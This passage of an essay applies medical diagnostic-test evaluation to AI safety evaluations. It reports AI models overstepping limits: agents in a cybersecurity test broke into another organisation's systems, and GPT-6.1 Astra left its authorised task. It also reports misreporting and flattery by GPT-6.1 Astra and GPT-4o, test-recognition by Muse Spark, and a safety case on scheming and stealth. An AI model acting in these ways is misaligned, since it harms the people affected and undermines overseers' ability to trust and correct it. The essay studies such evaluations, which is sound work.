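| 4 | 20% | Don't treat | Don't treat | Treat | 0.18 |
| 20 | 4.8% | Treat | Don't treat | Treat | 0.52 |
| 99 | 1% | Treat | Treat | Treat | 0 |

When B is 4, a doctor without the test treats nobody, so there is no gain. With the test, the doctor treats the 270 people in every 1,000 who test positive. The 90 who have the condition gain 4 units each, or 360 in total, and the 180 who don't have it lose 1 unit each. The net gain is 180 units per 1,000 people, or 0.18 per person. Economists call this gain the value of information. It doesn't include the cost of the test, so a test that costs more than 0.18 units per person isn't worth giving. A perfect test would be worth 0.4 units per person.

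When B is 20, a doctor without the test should treat everybody, so the benefit of testing comes from negative results. They spare 720 healthy people a needless treatment, which saves 720 units, but also leave 10 people with the condition untreated, which loses 200.

The test is equally accurate in all four rows, but it is worthless in two of them because neither result would change the decision. Even a positive result is too weak to justify treatment if B is 1, and even a negative result is too weak to justify withholding it if B is 99.

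Pauker and Kassirer also derived the range of disease probabilities in which testing is worthwhile. Below a "testing" threshold the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above a "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat without testing. When B is 4 and the test is free and harmless, these thresholds are 5.3% and 66.7%. If testing causes a loss of 0.05 units per person, the range shrinks to between 6.6% and 62.5%.

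For an AI evaluation, B is the harm that a safeguard or delay would avert if the model is dangerous, and C is the harm done by imposing it on a harmless model. Nobody knows either number well. If the model could cause a catastrophe, B is probably much larger than C, so the threshold is low. A developer that adds safeguards because it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability is in effect using a low threshold.

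B also depends on what other developers do. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if it could no longer control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections. Suppose three quarters of the harm would happen anyway because of a rival's model. B then falls from 4 to 1, the threshold rises from 20% to 50%, and the test in the example becomes worthless. This reasoning is valid for any developer, but if they all follow it, none of them will act on a warning.

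### Surgeons who operated anyway

A good test can leave treatment unchanged. *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial in lung cancer patients referred for surgery to establish how far their cancer had spread. Some also had positron emission tomography (PET), a scan that uses a radioactive tracer. PET identified patients who should not have an operation because the cancer had spread incurably to the middle of the chest. The researchers expected more patients in the PET group to avoid a thoracotomy, an operation that opens the chest, but the proportion who avoided it was no different from that in the group without PET.

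Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues give two reasons. Surgeons preferred to confirm the PET findings with the usual operation, which suggests that they did not fully trust the scan. They also strongly preferred to operate on all patients with stage IIIa disease, in which the cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes. A more convincing scan might overcome the distrust, but it would not change the decision of a surgeon who would operate even if certain that the scan was right.

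The researchers could work this out because they had recorded further tests, treatments and decisions as well as the number of operations. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues conclude that the treatment strategy was at fault rather than the scan. They also describe a trial of a rapid genetic test for telling viral from bacterial chest infections. The test did not speed up treatment because doctors still waited for the slower bacterial results.

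A doctor's own interests can also affect the threshold. Doctors who worry about malpractice claims may order more tests and demand more certainty before they change a patient's care. AI developers who want to avoid false alarms may likewise set a higher threshold.

### Safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of stronger protections against misuse and theft. These protections included classifiers, separate models that monitor conversations and block help with biological weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the decision to use them to test results. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on important evaluations, so Anthropic could not rule out that the new model needed the protections.

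But Anthropic also disclosed that it had decided earlier, after launching Sonnet 3.7, to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. Anthropic might well have launched Opus 4 with the same safeguards if the model had scored lower, so the results gave the company, at most, a reason not to drop its plan.

The evaluation of Sonnet 3.7 more plausibly changed a decision, though it was only one influence. The model had improved somewhat on tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic cites this as one sign that later models might soon cross its threshold. Anthropic also wanted to be ready early and to practise using the safeguards.

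Anthropic contrasts Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4, whose results did not approach the threshold. This comparison does not settle whether test results changed the decision, because the earlier plan covered only the most advanced model. In the accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Removing them for that reason would have been a clearer example of a result changing a decision.

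### Two Astra models

OpenAI had a written threshold before it tested GPT-6 Astra. Under its safety framework, a model has "Critical" cybersecurity capability if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI could not rule out this capability in Astra and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that Astra met the threshold. It released the model two days later with restricted access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

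Writing a threshold in advance makes it more credible that the result affected the decision, but some of the changes had other causes. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that incident, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test had compromised another organisation's systems. Days before the August announcement, staff had also said publicly that the company was slowing research to improve security. It is also unclear how long the evaluation delayed the release, because OpenAI had not announced a date.

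In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. But OpenAI had strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with each recent launch, so some of this improvement would probably have happened anyway.

The case of the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is simpler. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but cancelled the launch in September. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of whether it reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the same two reasons for the cancellation in a statement quoted in Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*,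 and said that the model had improved in other ways, such as being less lazy.

In this case, OpenAI planned to launch a model, got a bad result and cancelled the launch. Because cancelling a launch is expensive, it is better evidence that a result changed a decision than adding a safeguard the company already wanted. OpenAI also did not volunteer the news, but confirmed the decision after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

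It is harder to judge how much the evaluations contributed. OpenAI said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but outsiders don't know where the bar was or whether OpenAI had set it before seeing the results. The company may also have had commercial doubts about the model. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market flotations, which gave them reasons both to look careful and to release products. Most likely, the evaluations did stop the launch, but outsiders can't rule out other reasons.

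### A safety case without a known decision

Sometimes outsiders cannot tell whether an evaluation was meant to inform a decision. For example, Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use) for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and to understand its own situation. It used evaluations to argue that Gemini lacked these abilities.

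For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months examining the safety case's argument. They also read DeepMind's safety framework and the published documentation for Gemini 2.5, but still could not tell whether the safety case had informed the decision to deploy the model or was only exploratory research. They recommend that reviewers ask for an explicit statement of which decisions a safety case is meant to support.

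The intended decision determines how strong the evidence has to be. DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment". Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs products such as Android and Gmail. A mistake would do far more damage if the deployment covered all of Google, so B would be larger and the threshold for adding safeguards lower.

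The reviewers found the evidence too weak for a high-stakes decision. The evaluations moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. A weak negative result only slightly lowers the odds that a model has the capability. The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone having to hide anything.

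The review is also limited by DeepMind's small role in it. DeepMind clarified its main claim and could comment on a draft, but its internal records might show exactly how it used the case. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit for a public justification of a model release.

### Warnings that changed nothing

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The formal evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked the update. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against these results and launched the update. It began withdrawing the update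 three days after completing the launch, and later said that launching had been "the wrong call".

The warning may have been weaker evidence than it looks in hindsight. The testers had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. If testers say that something feels off about harmless updates nearly as often as harmful ones, the remark has a likelihood ratio close to 1. To judge this, OpenAI would need to know how often its testers had raised similar doubts about earlier updates, and how those updates turned out.

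OpenAI's procedures also made it unlikely that such a warning would stop a launch. Its safety evaluations could block a release, but they focused mostly on malicious users. Its launch process had no sycophancy evaluation, and it used tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra over how it reported its own actions is consistent with that change.

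A worrying result may also leave a release decision unchanged for a defensible reason. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* includes a finding by the evaluator Apollo Research that the Muse Spark model recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta found that this had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or launch decisions, and Meta released the model. If Meta's analysis is right, Apollo's finding gave it little reason not to, but Meta did the analysis itself and wanted to launch.

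### Writing the plan down first

Company accounts written after the fact are weak evidence at level 4. Outsiders usually learn the original plan, if at all, from the company that changed it, and even honest managers may misremember what they would have done. Companies also have more reason to publicise a delay than an uneventful release. Fineberg's group, by contrast, counted every CT patient, including the large majority whose treatment stayed the same. If a developer announces that evaluations altered three releases, nobody can calculate how often evaluations change a release without knowing how many releases the developer considered.

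Details that help readers interpret a result may also appear late. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its account of the model's safety testing, and six days later added an explanation of which alignment evaluations it had built after training the model. Whether an evaluation was built before or after training affects how much a good result means, because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training without behaving well elsewhere.

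*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls for developers to document and validate their reasons for deploying a model. This documentation would help reviewers judge whether a decision was reasonable, but they couldn't tell whether the evaluation changed the decision without a record made before the results came in.

Such a record could be short. Managers would write down the planned release date, safeguards and access, and what they would do after each possible result. The developer would make a record for every major model, including those it later released as planned, and an outside organisation could keep a dated copy. If managers had written that a model would get stronger safeguards whatever its score, nobody could later attribute the safeguards to the score. If every possible result led to the same action, managers would know before testing that the evaluation had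 no value for that decision.

Recording plans would still leave some problems. A developer could write a reckless plan to make the evaluation seem to have a large effect. People also do not always follow their plans, as the early CT studies showed.

A developer could run a small experiment instead of relying on stated plans. It would randomly divide experienced managers into two groups and give both the same file on a new model, but include the evaluation results in only one group's copy. Each manager would independently recommend a release date and safeguards. The difference between the two groups' recommendations would be an estimate of the results' effect. Everyone could see the full file before the company made the real decision.

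## Must the levels be established in order?

Drug companies test a new medicine in a fixed order: in the laboratory, then in a few people to see whether it is safe, then in larger groups to see whether it works. Later steps cost more and expose more people to the drug, so finding a bad drug early saves money and reduces harm. Many readers have taken Fryback and Thornbury's levels to require a similar order, in which researchers must establish a test's accuracy before they study its effect on doctors, and its effect on doctors before they study its effect on patients.

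Lijmer, Leeflang and Bossuyt argued in 2009 that it is a mistake to require the levels to be established in order. They searched the medical literature for schemes that evaluate tests in stages and found 19, published between 1978 and 2007. Most derive from the levels that radiologists devised in the 1970s. Lijmer and colleagues thought the schemes were useful for classifying studies and finding gaps in the research, but not as a sequence that every test has to follow. They also conceded that Fryback and Thornbury never proposed such a sequence. The 1991 paper ranks kinds of efficacy, and later writers turned the ranks into phases.

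Their main objection concerns accuracy, which most of the schemes put before any study of patients. An accuracy study needs a reference standard, and sometimes there isn't one, or the new test is better than the standard. *Study Design for Concurrent Development, Assessment, and Implementation of New Diagnostic Imaging Technology* (Hunink and Krestin, 2002) gives the example of conventional angiography, in which a doctor threads a tube into an artery, injects dye and takes X-rays. It was the usual reference standard for diseased arteries, but it sometimes misses vessels that are open. If a CT scan correctly shows such a vessel, an accuracy study will count the scan as wrong. For tests that predict how an illness will develop or track whether a treatment is working, it may be unclear what researchers should compare the results with.

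Lijmer and colleagues also saw no need to make studies of doctors' beliefs a required step. A trial that shows patients doing better is just as convincing if it never asked their doctors how likely they thought a diagnosis was. Researchers often skip this step anyway. *Evaluating the impact of malaria rapid diagnostic tests on patient-important outcomes in sub-Saharan Africa* covers 24 studies. Of these, 21 measured effects on treatment, 13 measured effects on health, and only one measured an effect on diagnosis.

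For the early work on a new marker, such as Sackett and Haynes's first phases, the critics do accept a fixed order.

### Tests that change faster than the research

Hunink and Krestin objected to the sequence mainly because it is slow. By the time researchers have completed it, hospitals have either adopted the new scan for its "beautiful images" or moved on to a newer one. Hunink and Krestin proposed developing, assessing and introducing a scan at the same time.

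In their example, researchers randomly assign patients with diseased leg arteries to have either CT or conventional angiography first. Doctors who are still unsure can then order the other test. The researchers track several measures over time, including costs, doctors' confidence in their treatment plans, and patients' health over six months. At the start, doctors might order conventional angiography for about 90% of the patients who have had CT. If that share falls, doctors are learning to rely on CT.

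Hunink and Krestin would also watch how willing doctors are to enter patients in the trial. If recruitment dropped from 70% of eligible patients to 20% within six months, the doctors would probably have made up their minds, and the trial could stop. This is the least convincing part of the proposal. Doctors' enthusiasm led American hospitals to install many CT scanners in the 1970s before anyone had shown a benefit to patients, and Hunink and Krestin warn that people who promote a new technology have their own biases. Random assignment and follow-up give some protection against such bias, but a short trial would detect only large differences in health.

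Later writers have drawn the process as a cycle. Walter, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating diagnostic strategies for early detection of cancer*, reviewed 16 frameworks and found that most left out the need to move back and forth between phases. *From biomarkers to medical tests*, by a European group of laboratory specialists, was one exception, and it contrasts its model with "linearly staged" ones. Walter and colleagues' own framework has five phases, from the first measurements of a test to its effects on a whole health system. A test that performs badly in a population where cancer is rare goes back to an earlier phase, perhaps for redesign.

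A cycle still has an order, and Walter and colleagues say a test should ideally complete four phases before it enters routine use, though they admit that hospitals often don't wait. The practical difference is that evidence can go out of date. They cite a median of nine years from when a primary care test is invented to when it is introduced, which is long enough for the test, the treatment and the alternatives to change.

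### How testing affects a patient's health

The test-treatment pathway of Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues is an alternative to levels. Researchers describe what happens to a patient under the old test and under the new one, identify the differences, and measure them. Bossuyt co-wrote both this framework and the 2009 critique, so the two are not independent. But the framework draws on a large collection of randomised trials, which show the many ways a test can help or harm.

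The procedure itself can do harm. Surgeons can check whether early breast cancer has spread by removing the lymph nodes in the armpit, or only the sentinel node, which the cancer would reach first. Patients who have the smaller operation get much less arm swelling and less numbness.

A test can also fail to give a readable result. In a trial of patients with acute chest pain, doctors referred more patients for an invasive X-ray of the heart's arteries after an exercise electrocardiogram than after an ultrasound of the heart under stress. The electrocardiogram was more often inconclusive, partly because some patients were unsuitable for it.

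Better accuracy helps when it leads to better treatment. In a trial on early bladder cancer, doctors who inspected the bladder under fluorescent light found and treated many more growths at the first examination than those using white light alone. The cancer also came back less often in the fluorescent-light group.

Doctors' confidence matters separately from accuracy. In a trial of the comparison that Hunink and Krestin had used as their example, doctors were more confident about their plans for surgery after conventional angiography than after CT, because calcium in the artery walls obscured the CT images.

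A test can help patients by giving results sooner. When patients on ventilators develop pneumonia, a laboratory test can show which antibiotics will work against the bacteria. In one trial, a rapid version of this test gave results 2.8 days earlier on average, and patients had fewer days of fever and spent less time on the ventilator.

Finally, testing affects what people think. Patients with low back pain who had an X-ray reported more pain and worse health than those who had only a consultation. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues suggest that the X-rays showed harmless irregularities, which gave patients a reason to think they were ill. Doctors' preferences matter too, as with the surgeons who operated on lung cancer patients despite the PET scans.

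The pathway is better than the levels for designing a study, because researchers can use it to decide what to record in case the trial finds no benefit. It is less useful for comparing many tests at once. A reviewer can sort 237 papers on radiology software into six levels, but would need a separate pathway for nearly every product.

### Is accuracy logically necessary?

Some of these trials seem to refute Fryback and Thornbury's claim that efficacy at each lower level is logically necessary for efficacy at the higher ones. The rapid antibiotic test helped because it was quick, and the smaller breast operation helped because it was gentler. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues therefore say that better accuracy is not always necessary for improving patients' health.

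The best defence of the claim is that a test can be accurate without being more accurate than its rival. The rapid test helped patients because its results were mostly right. If a machine named antibiotics at random, patients would die however fast it was. A quicker or safer test has to be nearly as accurate as the one it replaces, or at least the harm from its extra errors has to be smaller than the benefit of its speed or safety. If Fryback and Thornbury meant only that a test must be accurate enough for its purpose, these trials do not contradict them.

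Hysterosalpingography, a test for infertility, is a harder case. A doctor injects dye into the womb and takes X-rays to see whether the fallopian tubes are open. *Additional Patient Outcomes and Pathways in Evaluations of Testing* cites a systematic review in which significantly more women became pregnant after the test if the dye was oil-based than if it was water-based. Changes in later care did not explain the difference, so the women would presumably have benefited even if nobody had looked at the X-rays. A defender of the fixed order can answer that the oil acted as a treatment, whereas the levels describe the efficacy of diagnostic information. That seems right, but it limits the claim to benefits that come from the test result, and a hospital choosing between the dyes should also count pregnancies due to the dye itself.

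Even within that limit, the claim doesn't dictate the order of research. If a randomised trial shows that patients benefit because doctors receive a test's results, then the results must have been informative and somebody must have acted on them. The trial is therefore evidence for the lower levels too, and researchers don't have to demonstrate them separately beforehand. Fryback and Thornbury refer to demonstrating efficacy at each level, which makes it easy to confuse what must be true of a test with what researchers must already have shown.

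This matters for AI evaluations, which mostly lack a reference standard. If evaluators had to establish sensitivity and specificity first, they might never study whether evaluations improve decisions. They can study decisions now, but if they find no improvement, they will have trouble telling whether the evaluation was wrong or the managers ignored it.

### Randomised trials of tests

The most direct way to find out whether a test helps patients is to randomise people to different tests, treat them according to the results and compare their health. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* (Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial with 126 outpatients who had trouble swallowing and were at risk of pneumonia. The trial compared an X-ray examination with one that used a flexible endoscope. The result decided whether a patient needed a feeding tube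 or only changes in diet and behaviour, and the researchers then counted cases of pneumonia. Such a trial evaluates the test and the treatment together, so a disappointing result could be due to either.

These trials need many patients because most people get the same treatment whichever test they have. Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks (2015), in *Test-treatment RCTs are sheep in wolves' clothing*, call this the dilution effect. If 20% of patients have the disease and a new test detects an extra 20% of them, it changes the treatment of only 4% of everyone tested.

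Suppose treatment reduces the risk of death from 30% to 20% in people with the disease, nobody else dies, and sensitivity rises from 60% to 80% with no new false positives. Then 4.8% of all patients die with the old test and 4.4% with the new one. The table shows roughly how many people researchers would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Design | What researchers compare | People randomised | People tested |
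|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment trial | Treatment and no treatment in people known to have the disease | 580 | 0 |
| Classical trial of tests | Patients given the new test and patients given the old one | 86,000 | 86,000 |
| Discordant results only | Following the new test and following the old one when they disagree | 580 | 14,500 |

Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks give the increase in sample size as 25 times, the inverse of 4%. In this example, that is correct for the number of people tested in the third design but far too low for the classical trial. The classical trial has to be about 150 times as large as the treatment trial, because the 96% of patients whose treatment is the same add random variation without adding information.

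The third design gives everyone both tests and randomises only the patients whose results differ. But doctors then know they are treating a patient with conflicting results, which may affect what they do. In another design, everyone has the test but doctors receive the results for only a randomly chosen group. Hunink and Krestin cite a trial that used this method for MRI scans of women whose babies were in the breech position. When doctors had the results, more women gave birth vaginally and fewer had emergency caesareans. However, a doctor who knows that a result exists may insist on seeing it, and refusing can be hard to justify.

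Such trials are uncommon, which is unsurprising given these difficulties. *A capture-recapture analysis* (2012) estimated that 148 were published from 2004 to 2007, or 37 a year, using the overlap between two searches to estimate how many trials both missed. *Systematic survey of randomized trials evaluating the impact of alternative diagnostic strategies* (El Dib, Tikkinen and colleagues, 2017) examined a random sample of MEDLINE records and estimated that the database contained about 781 such trials by the end of 2013, excluding screening trials. By comparison, BMJ (2017) reports more than 6,500 studies of diagnostic accuracy over 40 years.

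The trials that exist seldom show a benefit. Siontis and colleagues, in *Diagnostic tests often fail to lead to changes in patient outcomes* (2014), analysed 140 of them and found a significant improvement for patients in 28 of 153 comparisons, or 18%. El Dib and colleagues found 103 trials in their sample. Eleven of the 63 that measured complications or other illness had a significant result, but only one of the 41 that measured deaths did. Chance would have produced about two significant results for deaths even if none of the tests had affected mortality.

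Most of these trials could not have settled whether the tests are useful, so their results don't show that most of the tests are useless. The median trial in El Dib and colleagues' sample had 248 patients, and of the 40 trials without a significant effect on deaths, only two were large enough to detect a 25% reduction reliably. Only 17 of the 103 trials had a strict protocol for how doctors should act on the results in both groups.

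Siontis and colleagues also found that effects on patients did not correlate with the tests' accuracy or with effects on further testing and treatment. Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks reply that expecting a correlation with accuracy assumes tests help only by being accurate, and that the amount of treatment is weak evidence of whether the right patients got it. They point to a trial of bedside ultrasound for injured patients, in which those who had the scan reached surgery in an average of 57 minutes instead of 166 and had fewer serious complications. They also advise against more such trials unless researchers can make them large enough, and favor wider use of models that combine separate evidence on each step.

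Dilution would be a serious problem for trials of AI evaluations. A company could randomly assign thousands of customised models to an extra audit, as suggested earlier. But if 1% of the models are dangerous and the audit catches an extra 20% of those, the audit changes what happens to only 20 models in 10,000. Randomising only the models on which two audits disagree would be more efficient. The company would then have to deliberately leave some flagged models in use, which is defensible only if the flags are unreliable and the possible harm is small.

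### Effects of testing an AI model

The pathway is useful for AI because evaluations also affect people other than through the accuracy of their results. Some tests can do harm directly. In the Hugging Face incident, a real break-in occurred during a cybersecurity test, which is roughly equivalent to a colonoscopy perforating the bowel. Publishing results can also do harm. A detailed account of the steps at which a model can help someone make a pathogen warns officials, but it can also help would-be attackers choose a model.

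If an evaluation takes four weeks and one model in twenty is dangerous, users wait four weeks for each of the nineteen harmless ones. Speed may therefore be worth some loss of accuracy, as it can be when diagnosing an injured patient. An eight-week laboratory trial of how much a model helps novices might be more informative than a set of questions that takes a day, but it can't affect a release decision that managers make in week three.

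A reassuring result might also make people careless. *Additional Patient Outcomes and Pathways in Evaluations of Testing* describes a study in which people screened for bowel cancer exercised less than people who were not screened, perhaps because they took a negative result as proof that they were healthy. Businesses that see a good safety report may likewise drop their own checks on a model. But reassurance is hard to predict. I.M. Matters (2013) reports on a review of trials in which patients at low risk of serious disease were tested partly to reassure them. Ten of the trials showed no overall long-term effect on whether symptoms continued, and the reviewers concluded that doctors overestimate the value of such testing. Researchers could test whether safety reports make businesses less careful by giving a model's report to only some businesses and comparing how much each group checks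 the model.

An evaluation probably has its largest direct effect when developers use it to improve the model. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, discuss AI scribes, which write up doctors' conversations with patients. Because doctors can't check every note, developers use a second AI model, a judge, to score the notes against written criteria. The judge corresponds to the diagnostic test and the scribe to the patient. If the developer uses the scores to train the scribe or choose its instructions, the judge becomes part of the treatment.

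Suppose a scribe leaves out the doctor's advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, and the judge doesn't notice. This is a realistic failure, since Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which judges of eight designs were little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed. If the developer keeps whichever version scores highest, such omissions lose no points and may become more common, so the scores can rise while the notes get worse. This can happen even without training, because trying many sets of instructions and keeping the best-scoring one has a similar effect.

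Studies of medical chatbots provide some evidence of this. In one study, judges that used the training criteria preferred the trained model, but judges without those criteria rated its answers lower for factual correctness. In another, the model learned to put off decisive advice, such as calling an ambulance, and to make up the lost points with extra suggestions. Its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's on physicians' criteria that the training had not used. Neither study measured harm to patients, and Abou Mrad and colleagues acknowledge that much of their evidence comes from preprints.

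Training a model to pass an evaluation can make it better, and would do so if the evaluation measured everything that mattered. But the developer can't use the same scores to find out whether the model has improved. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the new version with the old one on cases that played no part in development, with assessors who don't know which version they are judging. Even a secret set of cases stops being independent once the developer uses its results to guide revisions.

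The same applies to safety evaluations. Fixing whatever an audit detects leaves mainly the flaws it cannot detect, as with the appendicitis sign, and training models to pass the audit may also teach them to deceive in ways the audit misses. Researchers would then have to remeasure the audit's accuracy, even if they had already started studying its effects on decisions.

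## Can benefit be shown without an outcome trial?

Benefit can sometimes be inferred without an outcome trial by joining separate studies of accuracy, doctors' decisions and treatment. Reviewers call this linked evidence, and public bodies use it to decide which tests to recommend or pay for. Suppose a new test finds 90% of the people with a disease, the old test finds 80%, and good trials show that treating the disease saves lives. Reviewers could then infer, without an enormous trial comparing the two tests, that the new one would save more lives. The inference holds only if the patients in one study resemble those in the next, and they often differ.

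### A diagram of questions

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) advises American doctors on screening and prevention. Its reviewers begin by drawing an analytic framework, a diagram with the people eligible for screening on the left and health outcomes on the right. Arrows between them represent actions such as screening and treatment, and curved arrows lead to harms. Each arrow is a question for the reviewers to answer from published research. For cervical screening, the main questions are whether the smear test detects early disease and whether early detection reduces deaths.

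One long arrow runs directly from the people on the left to the health outcomes on the right. It represents trials that randomly assign people to screening or no screening and then measure their health. If several good trials exist, reviewers may not need to examine the shorter arrows.

The Task Force counts something as a health outcome only if patients can feel or experience it. Blood pressure and cholesterol are intermediate outcomes, so a reviewer who relies on them also needs evidence that links them to health. The same is true of cancer stage, the main outcome of the NHS-Galleri trial. The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials* (2024) describes research suggesting that trials which measure stage may not settle whether blood tests for many cancers save lives. In an accompanying editorial, Peter Bach argued that deaths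 from cancer remain the best measure. Bach was chief medical officer of DELFI Diagnostics, which also develops cancer blood tests.

Reviewers of genetic tests use a related scheme called ACCE, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention promotes as a list of 44 questions. It is named for its four parts: analytic validity (whether the laboratory reads the gene correctly), clinical validity (whether the result is associated with the disease), clinical utility (whether testing improves health), and ethical, legal and social implications.

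The same agency later set up a panel called EGAPP (Evaluation of Genomic Applications in Practice and Prevention), which combined ACCE with diagrams like the Task Force's. In 2009 the panel recommended offering people with newly diagnosed bowel cancer a test for Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of several cancers. It expected the testing to benefit the patients' relatives. The panel linked evidence that testing detects the syndrome, that relatives come forward for testing, and that regular colonoscopy protects those who carry it. In 2007 it had considered a genetic test for choosing antidepressants. Laboratories could read the genes accurately, but the panel did not find enough evidence that the results helped people with depression.

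### Linked evidence in Australia

Australia has long experience with the method. In 2005 its government made linked evidence compulsory in the reports it commissions for the Medical Services Advisory Committee (MSAC), which advises on public funding. MSAC's *Guidelines for preparing assessments for the Medical Services Advisory Committee* (2021) tell reviewers to look first for trials that follow patients from the test to their later health. If there are none, or they are inadequate, reviewers compare the new test with current practice in three steps:

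1. How does the accuracy of the two tests differ?
2. Does the new information change how doctors manage patients?
3. Do those changes improve patients' health?

Reviewers then have to judge whether the studies fit together. MSAC prefers direct evidence because uncertainty grows with every step between the test and the outcome.

If nobody has studied one of the steps, reviewers must leave it in the diagram and say so. For example, if a claim that a test improves health depends on the test changing management, they should not make the claim without evidence of that change. Reviewers can stop at accuracy if a new test replaces an old one and gives the same results, because doctors will presumably make the same decisions. They can't stop there if the test adds new information.

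Merlin, Lehman and colleagues (2013), in *The “linked evidence approach” to assess medical tests*, examined 89 Australian evaluations. Reviewers had completed all the links in 61% and used a shorter version in another 35%. They reported difficulties in 22 evaluations, most often because the reference standard was imperfect. Tests that rule out a disease were also difficult to evaluate, including BNP for heart failure, the blood test from Sackett and Haynes's example. A patient without heart failure may have one of many other conditions, and reviewers can't follow the treatment of each.

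Requiring linked evidence does not seem to have made Australia's funding decisions much stricter or more lenient. Merlin, Hiller and Ryan (2016), in *Impact of the “Linked Evidence Approach” Method on Policies to Publicly Fund*, compared decisions before and after the method became compulsory. The share of favourable decisions was 64% before and 59% after, a difference that could be due to chance. But temporary funding, which the committee grants while it waits for better evidence, fell from 27% of decisions to 1%. Merlin and colleagues suggest that linked evidence left the committee less uncertain, though the committee may have turned against temporary funding for other reasons. Firmer decisions are also not necessarily more correct. Neither study checked the reviewers' conclusions against later trials.

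### When accuracy is enough

Lord, Irwig and Simes set out in 2006 when accuracy studies are enough and when a randomised trial is needed. If a new test is about as sensitive as the old one but safer, or gives fewer false positives, doctors will still treat the same kind of patient, and the existing treatment trials still apply. A more sensitive test finds extra cases, unlike those in the treatment trials, which enrolled people whom the older test had detected. Accuracy studies are then enough only if the extra cases have the same kind of disease as the known ones, or if treatment works about equally well across the whole range of the disease.

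The extra cases that a new test detects are often milder. For instance, CT scans detect milder cases of blood clots in the lungs than the older radioactive scan does. In *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes*, Staub, Lord and colleagues divide the problem into two assumptions. The first is that treatment reduces risk by the same proportion in the extra cases as in the known ones. Trials that show similar effects in mild and severe disease would support this, as would a strong biological reason to expect them. The second is that the extra cases face enough danger without treatment to justify its harms. Researchers can check this by finding out how patients with mild disease fare.

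It therefore matters which cases a test finds. In a 2011 *BMJ* paper, Lord and colleagues report that CT colonography, a scan of the bowel, has a sensitivity of 96% for invasive cancer and 86% for medium and large polyps, but only 45% if polyps of every size count as disease. Another test that found twice as many tiny polyps would look far more sensitive on the last measure, but patients might gain nothing.

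Linked evidence is least reliable for the tests that look most promising. Merlin and colleagues conclude that a randomised trial is most needed when the new test is more accurate than the old one, because nobody knows how much the extra patients it detects will benefit.

### One event per 1,000 people

A worked example shows how much depends on this assumption. Of 1,000 people, 100 have a condition. The old test, with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, finds 80 cases and gives 45 false alarms. The new test, with 90% sensitivity and 93% specificity, finds 90 cases and gives 63 false alarms, which is 10 more cases and 18 more false alarms.

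Trials in patients found by the old test show that treatment cuts the risk of stroke from 30% to 20%. If the 10 extra cases respond in the same way, treating them prevents 10 × 0.10 = 1 stroke, and the total falls from 22 strokes per 1,000 people to 21.

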